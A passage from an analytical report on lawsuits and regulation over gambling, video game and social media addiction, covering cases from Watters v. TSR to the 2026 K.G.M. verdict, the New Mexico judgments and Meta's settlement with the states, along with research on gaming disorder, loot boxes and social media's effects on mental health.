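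Plaintiffs suing over betting apps have had to contend with the casino precedents. In 2024 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a suit by Sam Antar, a compulsive gambler who said that BetMGM had used bonuses and personal messages to keep him betting.

In April 2025 the city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel under its consumer-protection ordinance, alleging that they used customers' betting data to identify people with gambling problems and target them with bonuses. Because an app records every bet, evidence of what a company knew about a customer may be easier to find than it was in 2006, when a casino host had to recognise a heavy gambler such as Kephart. Like the states that sued the tobacco companies, Baltimore is not the user, so the defendants cannot tell a jury that the plaintiff chose to take the risk.

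## Video games: a disorder without an agreed cause, 1990 to today

Parents sued game companies over their children's deaths well before psychiatrists had a diagnosis for excessive play. The early lawsuits were about what a game depicted. Later ones were more like the complaints about slot machines because they focused on how a game kept people playing, though researchers knew much less about games than about slot machines.

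### Suits over deaths

Johnny Burnett, a Kentucky boy who had played Dungeons & Dragons with his friends for several years, died by suicide in September 1987. His mother, Sheila Watters, sued the game's publisher, TSR, alleging that the game had come to dominate his mind and that TSR had sold it to "mentally fragile" people without warning them. Although the game is played with dice and printed booklets, judges later relied on her case when parents sued over video games.

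In *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), a federal appeals court ruled for TSR without a trial. Judge David Nelson reasoned that the only way TSR could keep the game away from every fragile person was not to sell it. He also found no case in which a court had applied strict liability to words or pictures.

Watters had sworn that her son went to school, looked after a paper round and never caused her any problems. This evidence hurt her case in two ways. Nelson reasoned that if the boy's mother had not foreseen his suicide, TSR could not have foreseen it either. And because nothing suggested that he was psychotic or acting on an irresistible impulse, she could not use the exceptions to the rule that suicide breaks the causal chain. Evidence of a serious illness might have helped her use those exceptions, but TSR could then have blamed the illness. Nelson blamed neither the boy nor the game, and wrote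 that such tragedies "simply defy rational explanation".

In December 1997, 14-year-old Michael Carneal shot and killed three students at his high school in Paducah, Kentucky. He had regularly played Doom, Quake and other shooting games. The victims' parents sued the games' makers, along with companies behind a film and several websites, arguing that their material had desensitised him to violence. In *James v. Meow Media, Inc* (2002), Judge Danny Boggs upheld the dismissal of the case. He compared it with Kentucky rulings that a bar serving a drunk customer should foresee a car crash but not a shooting. He wrote that millions of people shoot characters on a screen and at most a handful shoot people in a classroom, so Carneal's reaction was "too idiosyncratic" for the companies to anticipate.

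That comparison is persuasive about what the companies could foresee, but it is weak evidence about cause. A product could double a very rare risk and still leave nearly all its users unharmed. The judges dismissed the case before trial, so neither side had to show whether the games raised the risk.

Boggs also thought holding companies liable for the ideas in their games would raise serious problems under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. But he noted that some features of a game, such as its controls, communicate very little, and that the parents had not complained about those. In 2011 the US Supreme Court confirmed that video games are protected speech when it struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. After that, lawyers had good reason to sue over a game's rewards and lack of warnings instead of its story and images.

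### Smallwood and the user agreement

Craig Smallwood of Hawaii had already tried this approach against NCsoft, the South Korean company behind the online role-playing game Lineage II. He alleged that he had played the game for more than 20,000 hours between 2004 and 2009, roughly ten hours a day. According to the allegations in *Smallwood v. Ncsoft Corp* (2010), he felt euphoria while playing, became addicted, and could no longer function independently. He was hospitalised and needed therapy three times a week. He said NCsoft knew that games could be addictive and had never warned him.

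He also complained that NCsoft had banned him in 2009 for allegedly trading in-game goods for real money, which he denied doing. He suspected that the company was pushing players towards its newer game, Aion.

NCsoft relied on its user agreement, which limited its liability to the fees a player had paid in the previous six months. It calculated that Smallwood could recover at most $65. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that he had made a valid contract by clicking "I agree". But Texas law governed the agreement, and under that law a company cannot use a contract to escape liability in advance for gross negligence, meaning an almost complete lack of care. The judge dismissed the claims of misrepresentation and unfair trade practices but let those of negligence and gross negligence continue. The user agreement still limited what Smallwood could recover for ordinary negligence.

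The judge had to assume that Smallwood's allegations were true, so the ruling is not evidence that Lineage II is addictive. Two weeks later, NCsoft filed *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Complaint*, which listed 29 defences, including misuse, assumption of risk and contributory negligence. The company also planned to argue that any emotional distress or medical problems were "the sole result of a pre-existing condition". A company can plead all of these defences at once, before it has to prove any of them.

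### Two diagnoses

In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed "internet gaming disorder" in DSM-5 as a condition needing further study, not yet an official diagnosis. The proposed criteria closely followed those for gambling disorder. The World Health Organization went further and included "gaming disorder" in ICD-11, the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases. It published ICD-11 in 2018, and member states adopted it in 2019.

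| | Internet gaming disorder (DSM-5) | Gaming disorder (ICD-11) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Condition for further study | Recognised disorder, in effect since January 2022 |
| Symptoms | Any five of nine, including preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, lying about play and playing to escape a bad mood | All three of impaired control, priority over other activities and continued play despite harm |
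| Severity | Significant impairment or distress | Significant impairment in family life, education, work or another important area |
| Usual period | 12 months | 12 months |

A person can meet five or more of the nine DSM-5 criteria in 256 ways, and two people with five symptoms each may share only one. A teenager who plays to forget a miserable home and lies about it could therefore receive the same label as one who cannot stop despite failing at school. The ICD-11 definition is narrower because it requires all three of its features. Neither definition specifies whether the cause lies in the player, the game or the player's circumstances.

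In *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder proposal* (2017), Espen Aarseth and more than twenty other researchers asked the World Health Organization to withdraw its proposal. They argued that the research was of low quality, that experts did not agree on the symptoms, and that the criteria leaned too heavily on those for drugs and gambling. For example, thinking about something all day probably indicates a problem if it is heroin, but may only indicate a hobby if it is a game. They feared that a diagnosis would feed a moral panic, stigmatise healthy players and lead doctors to treat children who were not ill.

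Their concern about false positives is reasonable when a disorder is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 players have it, and a questionnaire identifies 90 of those 100. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, that adds 495 false positives, or about 85% of everyone flagged. A careful clinical interview could rule out many of them, but a parent or school might rely on the questionnaire alone.

Many of the same critics repeated their case in 2018. Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues replied in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2018) that the critics had overlooked clinical and public health needs. People were already seeking help, they wrote, and a recognised diagnosis would make treatment and prevention easier. The requirement for significant impairment also excludes people who just play a lot. Rumpf and colleagues warned that the games industry might deny the disorder to reduce its own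 responsibility, and that scholars of games and media might lend support to that position.

Gambling companies had funded research on disordered gamblers, while the games industry's trade associations campaigned against the diagnosis of gaming disorder. One plausible reason is that people already thought gambling was risky, so gambling companies benefited from attributing the risk to a few customers, whereas game companies were defending a children's pastime, and a disorder named after it could make it seem dangerous.

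### How many players, and why

Andrew Przybylski, Netta Weinstein and Kou Murayama tested the DSM-5 criteria in four surveys of 18,932 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. In *Internet Gaming Disorder* (2017), they reported that more than two-thirds of players had no symptoms, and that between 0.3% and 1.0% of the general population might qualify for a diagnosis. They concluded that online games may be much less addictive than gambling.

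Critics of the diagnosis can cite these figures as evidence that most play is harmless, but in a country of 50 million adults they would still mean 150,000 to 500,000 people with a possible disorder. Matthew Stevens and colleagues (2021) combined 53 studies and reached a higher worldwide estimate of about 3%, or about 2% when they counted only studies with better samples. Much of the variation comes from researchers using different questionnaires and cut-off scores.

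Evidence about cause is weaker still. Weinstein, Przybylski and Murayama also surveyed American adults twice, six months apart. When people's basic psychological needs, such as feeling competent and close to others, were unmet, they tended to develop more symptoms. People with more symptoms later reported that fewer of these needs were met. The researchers found no direct evidence that the disorder worsened health over that period. Their results fit a user-pathology explanation, in which unhappy people retreat into games, but also one in which heavy play crowds out friends and other activities. They did not compare game designs, so they could not test whether some games are more likely than others to cause problems.

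### Limits on playing time

South Korea and China restricted when minors could play. From November 2011, South Korea required companies to block children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Researchers later found little effect on sleep, and one often-quoted estimate was a gain of about a minute and a half a night. Many teenagers could log in with a parent's identity number or switch to mobile games, which the law did not cover. South Korea abolished the rule at the start of 2022 and left it to families to request limits.

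China was stricter. In 2019 it limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. From 2021 it allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

David Zendle and colleagues examined the 2019 limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). They used records of more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts, so they did not have to ask teenagers whether they were breaking the law. They found that heavy play did not fall, and that an account was slightly more likely to be played heavily in any given week after the limits than before.

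The records did not include players' ages, so minors may have played less while adults played more. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the limits halved heavy play among them, the total would fall by only 10%, which a modest rise among adults could offset. The study is good evidence that the 2019 limits did not noticeably reduce heavy play overall, but weaker evidence about children. It does not cover the much tighter limits of 2021.

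The two countries tested curfews without requiring companies to make the games themselves safer. A company could obey every rule and still offer daily rewards that players lose if they miss a day, or matches that players cannot leave without letting down a team. The curfews' disappointing results therefore do not show that changing those features would fail.

### Loot boxes

A loot box is a virtual package whose contents a player learns only after opening it. Many games sell them for real money, and the best prizes are usually rare. If each box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants, the player will spend $200 on average to get it. About 37% of players would still not have it after buying 100 boxes.

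Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed 7,422 players for *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018). Players with more severe gambling problems tended to spend more on loot boxes. The survey could not establish whether loot boxes led to gambling problems or attracted people who already had them. In either case, companies could be profiting from vulnerable players.

In April 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator declared that paid loot boxes in several popular games broke the country's gambling law. Offenders could face prison and fines of up to €800,000, or twice that when minors were involved. Some large companies removed loot boxes from their Belgian games. But in 2022 Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still sold random rewards. In *Breaking Ban* (2023), he argued that the regulator had barely enforced the law. It is therefore hard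 to tell from Belgium whether an enforced ban would reduce harm. Players may have moved from the companies that removed loot boxes to companies that didn't comply.

The Dutch gambling regulator imposed a €10 million penalty on Electronic Arts over loot boxes in its FIFA football games, but the country's highest administrative court overturned it in 2022. The judges reasoned that the boxes were part of a larger game of skill, not a separate game of chance.

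American regulators have concentrated on misleading sales practices, which they can prove without showing that a game is addictive. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over Federal Trade Commission charges that confusing buttons had led players to make unwanted purchases. It paid another $275 million over children's privacy. In 2025 the company behind Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent.

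### Addiction suits in Arkansas and the federal courts

In 2023, American families began filing a new wave of lawsuits over video game addiction. In *Dunn et al v. Activision Blizzard Inc et al*, parents in Arkansas alleged that Call of Duty and other games had caused their child's internet gaming disorder and brain damage. Activision replied that players had agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas put the case on hold for arbitration. Judge James Moody did the same in *Johnson v. Activision Blizzard, Inc* (2025). According to PocketGamer.biz's *Plaintiff drops game addiction lawsuits against industry giants*, a plaintiff also withdrew suits in Arkansas and Ohio in which the companies had invoked the First Amendment and their user agreements.

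Lawyers twice asked a panel of federal judges to put the suits before one judge, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation (MDL). The panel refused in June 2024 and again in December 2025. By then families had filed 39 suits, mostly about Roblox, Fortnite and Minecraft, which their lawyers called "gateway" games. In its second order, *In re* (2025), the panel expected other games to bear on the question of cause, because the plaintiffs did not claim that the children had played only those three. A smoker could also have used several brands, but they all contained the same addictive drug, while games differ much more and a child may play dozens. The panel noted that judges had dismissed or paused all fifteen suits from the first request.

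Some judges rejected the claims themselves. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, Roblox won a dismissal that the law professor Eric Goldman called decisive in *Video Game Addiction Case Mostly Sent to Arbitration*. The ruling relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. In August 2025 a Missouri federal judge ruled for Google and Roblox in another suit. Goldman acknowledged in *Google and Roblox Defeat Videogame Addiction Lawsuit* that there were probably real tragedies behind such cases, but he doubted that the defendants had caused them and thought the suits threatened free speech. A Georgia judge dismissed a complaint of more than 200 pages as too broad and vague, though the plaintiff could try again (Field 2025, *Google, Roblox Beat Gamer's Addiction Suit In Ga., For Now*).

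Families kept suing game companies in 2026, after a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms. Crowell & Moring's *Gaming Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that an Alabama mother sued Epic and Roblox in April over what she called random rewards aimed at minors. In May a Pennsylvania judge sent another family's suit against Epic, Roblox and Microsoft to arbitration (Kang, 2026, *Roblox, Microsoft, Epic Win Arbitration Bid In Addiction Suit*). Walker (2026), in *Epic And Roblox Sued For Allegedly Creating Deliberately Addictive Games*, reported another suit in October but thought the complaint was too poor to explore the subject usefully.

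Arbitration leaves open whether the player was to blame. But it usually takes place in private, so the public may never see internal documents like those that weakened the tobacco companies' defence.

### California and Quebec

In California's state courts, many of the suits are in a coordinated proceeding before Judge Lawrence Riff in Los Angeles. In August 2026 he tentatively decided to send four of five suits to arbitration, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge tentatively sends most video game addiction claims to arbitration* (2026). In the fifth, Roblox had not shown that a parent agreed to arbitrate.

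Riff took a different view of a suit against Epic and Roblox by a teenager known as I.H.G. Minors can generally cancel a contract, and I.H.G. had cancelled Epic's user agreement. Epic then found accounts that it said showed he had kept playing Fortnite, and it argued that he had accepted the agreement again by doing so. Riff rejected this argument on 3 September, ruling that the alleged addiction had impaired the boy's ability to stop voluntarily, so his continued play did not revive the agreement (Daily Journal, *Fortnite addiction keeps teen's claims out of arbitration*, 2026).

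Riff treated continued use as a possible symptom of addiction. The High Court of Australia had reasoned almost the opposite way about Harry Kakavas, treating his planned visits to the casino as evidence that he could choose. Riff's ruling decided only where the case would be heard, and I.H.G. still has to prove that he was addicted and that the games' design was a cause.

In Quebec, the parents of three children sought permission to bring a class action against Epic. They alleged that Fortnite was as addictive as a drug, and that one child had played more than 7,000 matches in under two years. In December 2022 Justice Sylvain Lussier allowed the case to proceed. He found no evidence that Epic had set out to make an addictive game, but thought that Fortnite might still be addictive and that the law might presume Epic knew it. He pointed out that people had not recognised the harm of tobacco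 overnight. At this stage, the parents needed only an arguable case. They also had an advantage over most American families, because Quebec's consumer law prohibits companies from forcing consumers into arbitration by contract.

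## Social media: from screen-time advice to jury verdicts, 1996 to 2026

### Internet addiction and self-control

In August 1996, the psychologist Kimberly Young told the annual convention of the American Psychological Association that some people were addicted to the internet. She had turned the criteria for pathological gambling, which psychiatrists later adapted for video games, into eight questions, and she counted anyone who answered yes to at least five as dependent. The 396 dependent users in her study averaged 38.5 hours a week online, compared with 4.9 hours for 100 other users. The participants had volunteered after seeing advertisements or online notices, so the study could not measure how common the problem was.

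Young also found that dependent users spent most of their time in chat rooms and multiplayer text games, where other people answered immediately, while non-dependent users mostly used email and looked up information. She concluded that the internet itself was not addictive but that some of its applications played a large part in dependence. Yet she developed a treatment for the user, in which patients rearranged their day, set weekly targets and carried cards listing the damage their internet use had done.

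Doctors gave parents similar advice about screen time. In 2001 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended no more than one or two hours of entertainment media a day. In 2016 it dropped that figure for school-age children and suggested that each family draw up its own media plan.

In 2018 technology companies began to offer tools for self-control. Apple added Screen Time to the iPhone, and Facebook and Instagram let people see how many minutes they spent on the apps each day and set a reminder, which they could dismiss with a tap. The approach resembled responsible gambling in that the company provided information but left users to restrain themselves.

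Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested a stricter tool on about 2,000 American adults for *Digital Addiction* (2022). Participants set their own limits for the next day. Some had to wait before they could override them, and others could not override them at all. The tool cut their use of social media and similar apps by 16%. The economists estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use. In 2024 Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok and quoted internal documents in which its time-limit tool for teenagers, which they could easily switch off, reduced average use only from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. TikTok replied that the lawsuit took old documents out of context.

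### The 2021 leak

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, had copied before she left. Facebook, which owned Instagram, renamed itself Meta the next month. The company's researchers had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In another presentation, they reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

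Facebook objected that the newspaper had left out the favourable results. The researchers had asked teenagers about twelve problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. For every problem except body image, girls who had it were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Both accounts of the research can be accurate, but neither establishes cause, because the researchers had asked teenagers for their own opinions.

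The leak also showed that Facebook had tested hiding the number of "likes" on posts, a number teenagers said made them anxious. Employees saw no change in overall well-being, but the company still gave users the option to hide the counts.

The documents mattered in court mainly for failure-to-warn claims, because they showed what the company knew before most of the lawsuits were filed. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that state attorneys general opened an investigation after the articles appeared.

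The lawsuits made more research public. In a brief released in November 2025, plaintiffs' lawyers described a 2020 project in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The lawyers alleged that Meta then ended the project and kept the result to itself. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed.

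### The size of the effect

Outside researchers have argued for years about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health and by how much. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). Because the results of such analyses depend on which questions and control variables researchers choose, they ran thousands of reasonable analyses and compared the results. Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In one survey, wearing glasses was more strongly associated with lower well-being than technology use was.

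Even a percentage that small can reflect a difference that matters. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 teenagers are heavy users and 15% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of the other 8,000. Heavy use then explains about 0.4% of the variation in depression. At the lower rate, 200 heavy users would be depressed instead of 300, so if heavy use caused the whole difference, it would be responsible for 100 cases. That is one in three cases among heavy users. The relative risk would be 1.5, well short of the doubling that some American courts have looked for.

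In 2020, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected that the study combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. They reported stronger associations for girls who used social media. But surveys of this kind cannot rule out that unhappy teenagers simply spend more time online.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The people who left gained about an hour a day and spent more time with friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a much larger experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 election and published in 2025, people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations and people who left Instagram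 by 0.04. The gain from leaving Instagram was largest among women under 25, at about 0.11.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's college-by-college expansion across the United States, which began in 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived at their college, which they attributed largely to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. This is some of the best evidence that social media can do harm, but it is less helpful to plaintiffs who blame infinite scroll and autoplay, because early Facebook had neither.

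Newer studies of children have had mixed results. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children from about age 10. Those whose social media use became increasingly compulsive had roughly twice the risk of later suicidal behaviour, but total screen time at the start was not linked to that risk. Compulsive use could itself be a symptom of growing distress, so the study does not show that it caused the behaviour. In January 2026, University of Manchester researchers reported that, among about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, those who spent more time on social media in one year did not have more symptoms of anxiety or depression the next.

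Official bodies have disagreed about this research. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. Later that year, a National Academies committee concluded that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The experiments make it fairly likely that social media causes a small average harm, at least to young women. They do not show that Instagram made any particular teenager ill, so a plaintiff also needs evidence about her own life.

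### From content to design

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars American courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For most of this period, a parent who sued over a video that encouraged dieting would usually lose before the court considered whether the video had caused harm. To get past Section 230, lawyers needed a complaint about something the company itself had made.

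In May 2017, three young men in Wisconsin, aged 17 to 20, died when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. Two of the families sued Snap, Snapchat's owner. They alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew of this belief and of earlier crashes.

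In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed the suit to continue. Judge Kim Wardlaw reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as a publisher. Snap could have removed the filter or changed its rewards without monitoring users' posts, so Section 230 did not apply. She did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash. Her ruling let the parents argue that Snap should have expected careless driving, much as a judge had held in 1968 that General Motors had to design for collisions.

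The Speed Filter was easy to classify because Snap's own software produced the number on the screen, and the danger came from taking the picture rather than looking at it. An endless feed is harder to classify because it consists of other people's posts.

Two California judges faced that problem in 2023, when they ruled on the first large groups of social media suits. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversaw the coordinated state proceeding (JCCP) in Los Angeles, let negligence claims over the platforms' design continue but dismissed the product-liability claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversaw the federal proceeding (MDL) in Oakland, considered the platforms' features one at a time.

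| Feature or omission | Federal design claim in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Could continue |
| No good tools for users to limit their own time | Could continue |
| Accounts that are hard to delete | Could continue |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Could continue |
| Feeds with no end | Barred by Section 230 |
| Recommendation algorithms | Barred by Section 230 |
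| Notifications about other users' posts | Barred by Section 230 |

Gonzalez Rogers also let the plaintiffs argue that the companies had failed to warn them of known risks, even risks from features in the lower half of the table. A company could meet this duty by publishing its own warning, without changing what anyone else had posted. Meta appealed, and the plaintiffs' law firm Gupta Wessler (2025) argued that Meta had not shown that Section 230 limits such a claim. In August 2026 the appeals court dismissed the appeals by Meta and TikTok as premature. The companies have to wait until the trial court has finished with a case, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains. The appeals court described Section 230 as "a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", according to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide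 Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). It did not decide whether the table's dividing line is in the right place.

### Why K.G.M. sued for negligence

The first suit to reach a jury was in Kuhl's court. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as K.G.M. and called Kaley by her lawyers. Several thousand people had similar claims, and Kuhl had selected hers as a bellwether trial, a test of how juries respond.

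Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are services, not products, partly because they are intangible, so K.G.M. could not use strict liability. Kuhl thought neither of California's tests for a defective design would work, since everyone uses a platform differently. She wrote that applying product law would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She considered negligence more adaptable to new technology.

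SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* disputes this reasoning, arguing that the feed, autoplay and notifications work the same way for everyone even if an algorithm chooses different posts for each person, much as a hammer is the same product whatever its owner builds. Other judges have been more open to this view. Gonzalez Rogers treated particular features as products without deciding whether a whole platform is one. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about teenagers who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, a Los Angeles judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy".

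Because of the label, K.G.M. now had to prove that Meta had been careless. The trial was therefore largely about what executives had known and done, which suited lawyers who had the company's internal documents.

### The evidence and the verdict

K.G.M. testified that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that as a child she was on social media "all day long". Euronews (2026) reported that this was sometimes up to 16 hours a day. She said social media had worsened her mental health, and her lawyers, led by Mark Lanier, blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

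Meta blamed the plaintiff's turbulent home life and told the jury that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was closer to television than to social media. Its records showed that she had spent an average of about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, the part of the service with an endless feed (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*). Both companies pointed to the safety settings they offered.

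Kuhl told the jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen. They then answered seven questions about each company on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). For Meta, the first two were whether it had been negligent in the design or operation of Instagram and whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The other five concerned warnings. They covered whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way, whether users would fail to realise this, whether a reasonable company would have warned them, and whether the missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

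Under California law, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. K.G.M.'s lawyers could therefore accept that her home life had hurt her and still win. Meta's remark about the therapists was evidence that social media was not the main cause, but the jurors did not have to decide whether it was.

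On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury answered yes to every question for both companies. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M., who needed nine. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to add punitive damages.

| | Meta (70%) | YouTube (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
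| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* for damages let jurors divide responsibility only between Meta and YouTube, whose percentages had to add up to 100. Jurors in the Olympus trial had assigned a share to the hospital, but these jurors could not assign one to K.G.M. or her family. Evidence about K.G.M.'s home could still persuade them that the companies had caused none of the harm, or that the damages should be lower.

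### The refusal of a new trial

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Meta argued that the evidence had repeatedly tied K.G.M.'s troubles to what she watched, not to the design (Claims Journal, 2026). Unlike the defence about her home, this argument located at least part of the cause on Instagram, but in other people's posts, for which Meta claimed the protection of Section 230. The companies also said that her own expert on specific causation had made concessions that left too little evidence to support the verdict, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta, Google challenge landmark addiction verdict, seek new trial*.

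Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June. She found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages, and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected the companies, as MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reported. She also found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had hurt K.G.M. regardless of which posts she saw, according to OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026). Her ruling means only that a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict, whether or not she would have done so herself.

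Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A Meta spokesperson repeated that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The scientific evidence supports the claim of complexity, but the claim about a single app does not answer the jury's finding that Instagram was one cause among others.

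### New Mexico

The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay the state of New Mexico $375 million. The state had sued under its consumer-protection law, and the jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that investigators from the state's Justice Department had worked undercover to gather evidence that adults used the platforms to prey on children. Like the states that sued the tobacco companies, New Mexico had an advantage over individual plaintiffs, because Meta could not blame the harm on the plaintiff's personal history, such as a difficult childhood.

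A judge heard the second part of the case without the jury. In August he found that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to adopt safety measures, according to CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026). The two sums total $942 million, about 157 times what K.G.M. won.

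In October another New Mexico case led to a far larger penalty of $25 billion. A jury had found that Meta misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and about how it handled hate speech. The case was not about addiction, but it shows that penalties for misleading the public can far exceed compensation for one person's injury. Meta has said it will appeal.

### The settlement with the states

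The federal trial of the states' claims opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of breaking their consumer-protection laws. They and 25 other states also accused it of illegally collecting data about children under 13. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reported that the states planned to focus on design and deception and avoid content because of Section 230. Eight jurors were to advise Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who would decide the case. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought very unlikely.

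Eight days later, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general from the states and territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. About $600 million of that is for an older dispute over the sharing of Facebook users' data with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica (MLex, 2026). Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, apparently because it includes a separate sum for Texas.

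The strictest limits and some of the money depend on Meta's rivals. The table uses figures from MLex and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), which gives the minimum payment as $12.2 billion.

| Term | If rivals do not join | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by Meta | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
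| Daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours for Instagram and Facebook combined, for five years | One hour on each platform, for ten years |
| Block at night | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., for ten years |

According to Ortutay and Chan, Meta has to pay the last part only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and together match that payment. Meta therefore has a reason to press its competitors to accept the same limits, and it publicly urged them to do so on the day it settled. The minimum payment comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The time limits could cost it more if teenagers move to other apps.

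Other terms apply regardless of what Meta's rivals do. Instagram and Facebook must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. They must stop sending notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta must also check ages more reliably and offer a feed not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and can report concerns to the attorneys general. A court order bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

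These terms go well beyond the reminders of 2018. The limits are on by default and, according to the California announcement, only a parent can lift them. Past experience suggests caution about the results. Many teenagers could get around South Korea's gaming curfew, so the new limits will depend heavily on the age checks. Facebook tested hiding likes and found no improvement in well-being. A teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram can also open TikTok. The pauses and notification limits are more promising because they change how the product holds attention, but nobody has yet published results from them.

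The auditor may prove as important as the time limits, because outsiders had little means of checking Meta's earlier protections, which former employees and child-safety experts have long called superficial. But neither attorney general's announcement mentions a public archive of company documents like the one that followed the tobacco settlement.

### The cases that ended before a verdict

Meta and its competitors settled most of the other test cases. In May 2026, shortly before the first trial in the federal proceeding was due to begin, the four companies agreed to pay a Kentucky school district $27 million, including $9 million from Meta. The district had blamed the platforms for a mental-health crisis in its schools.

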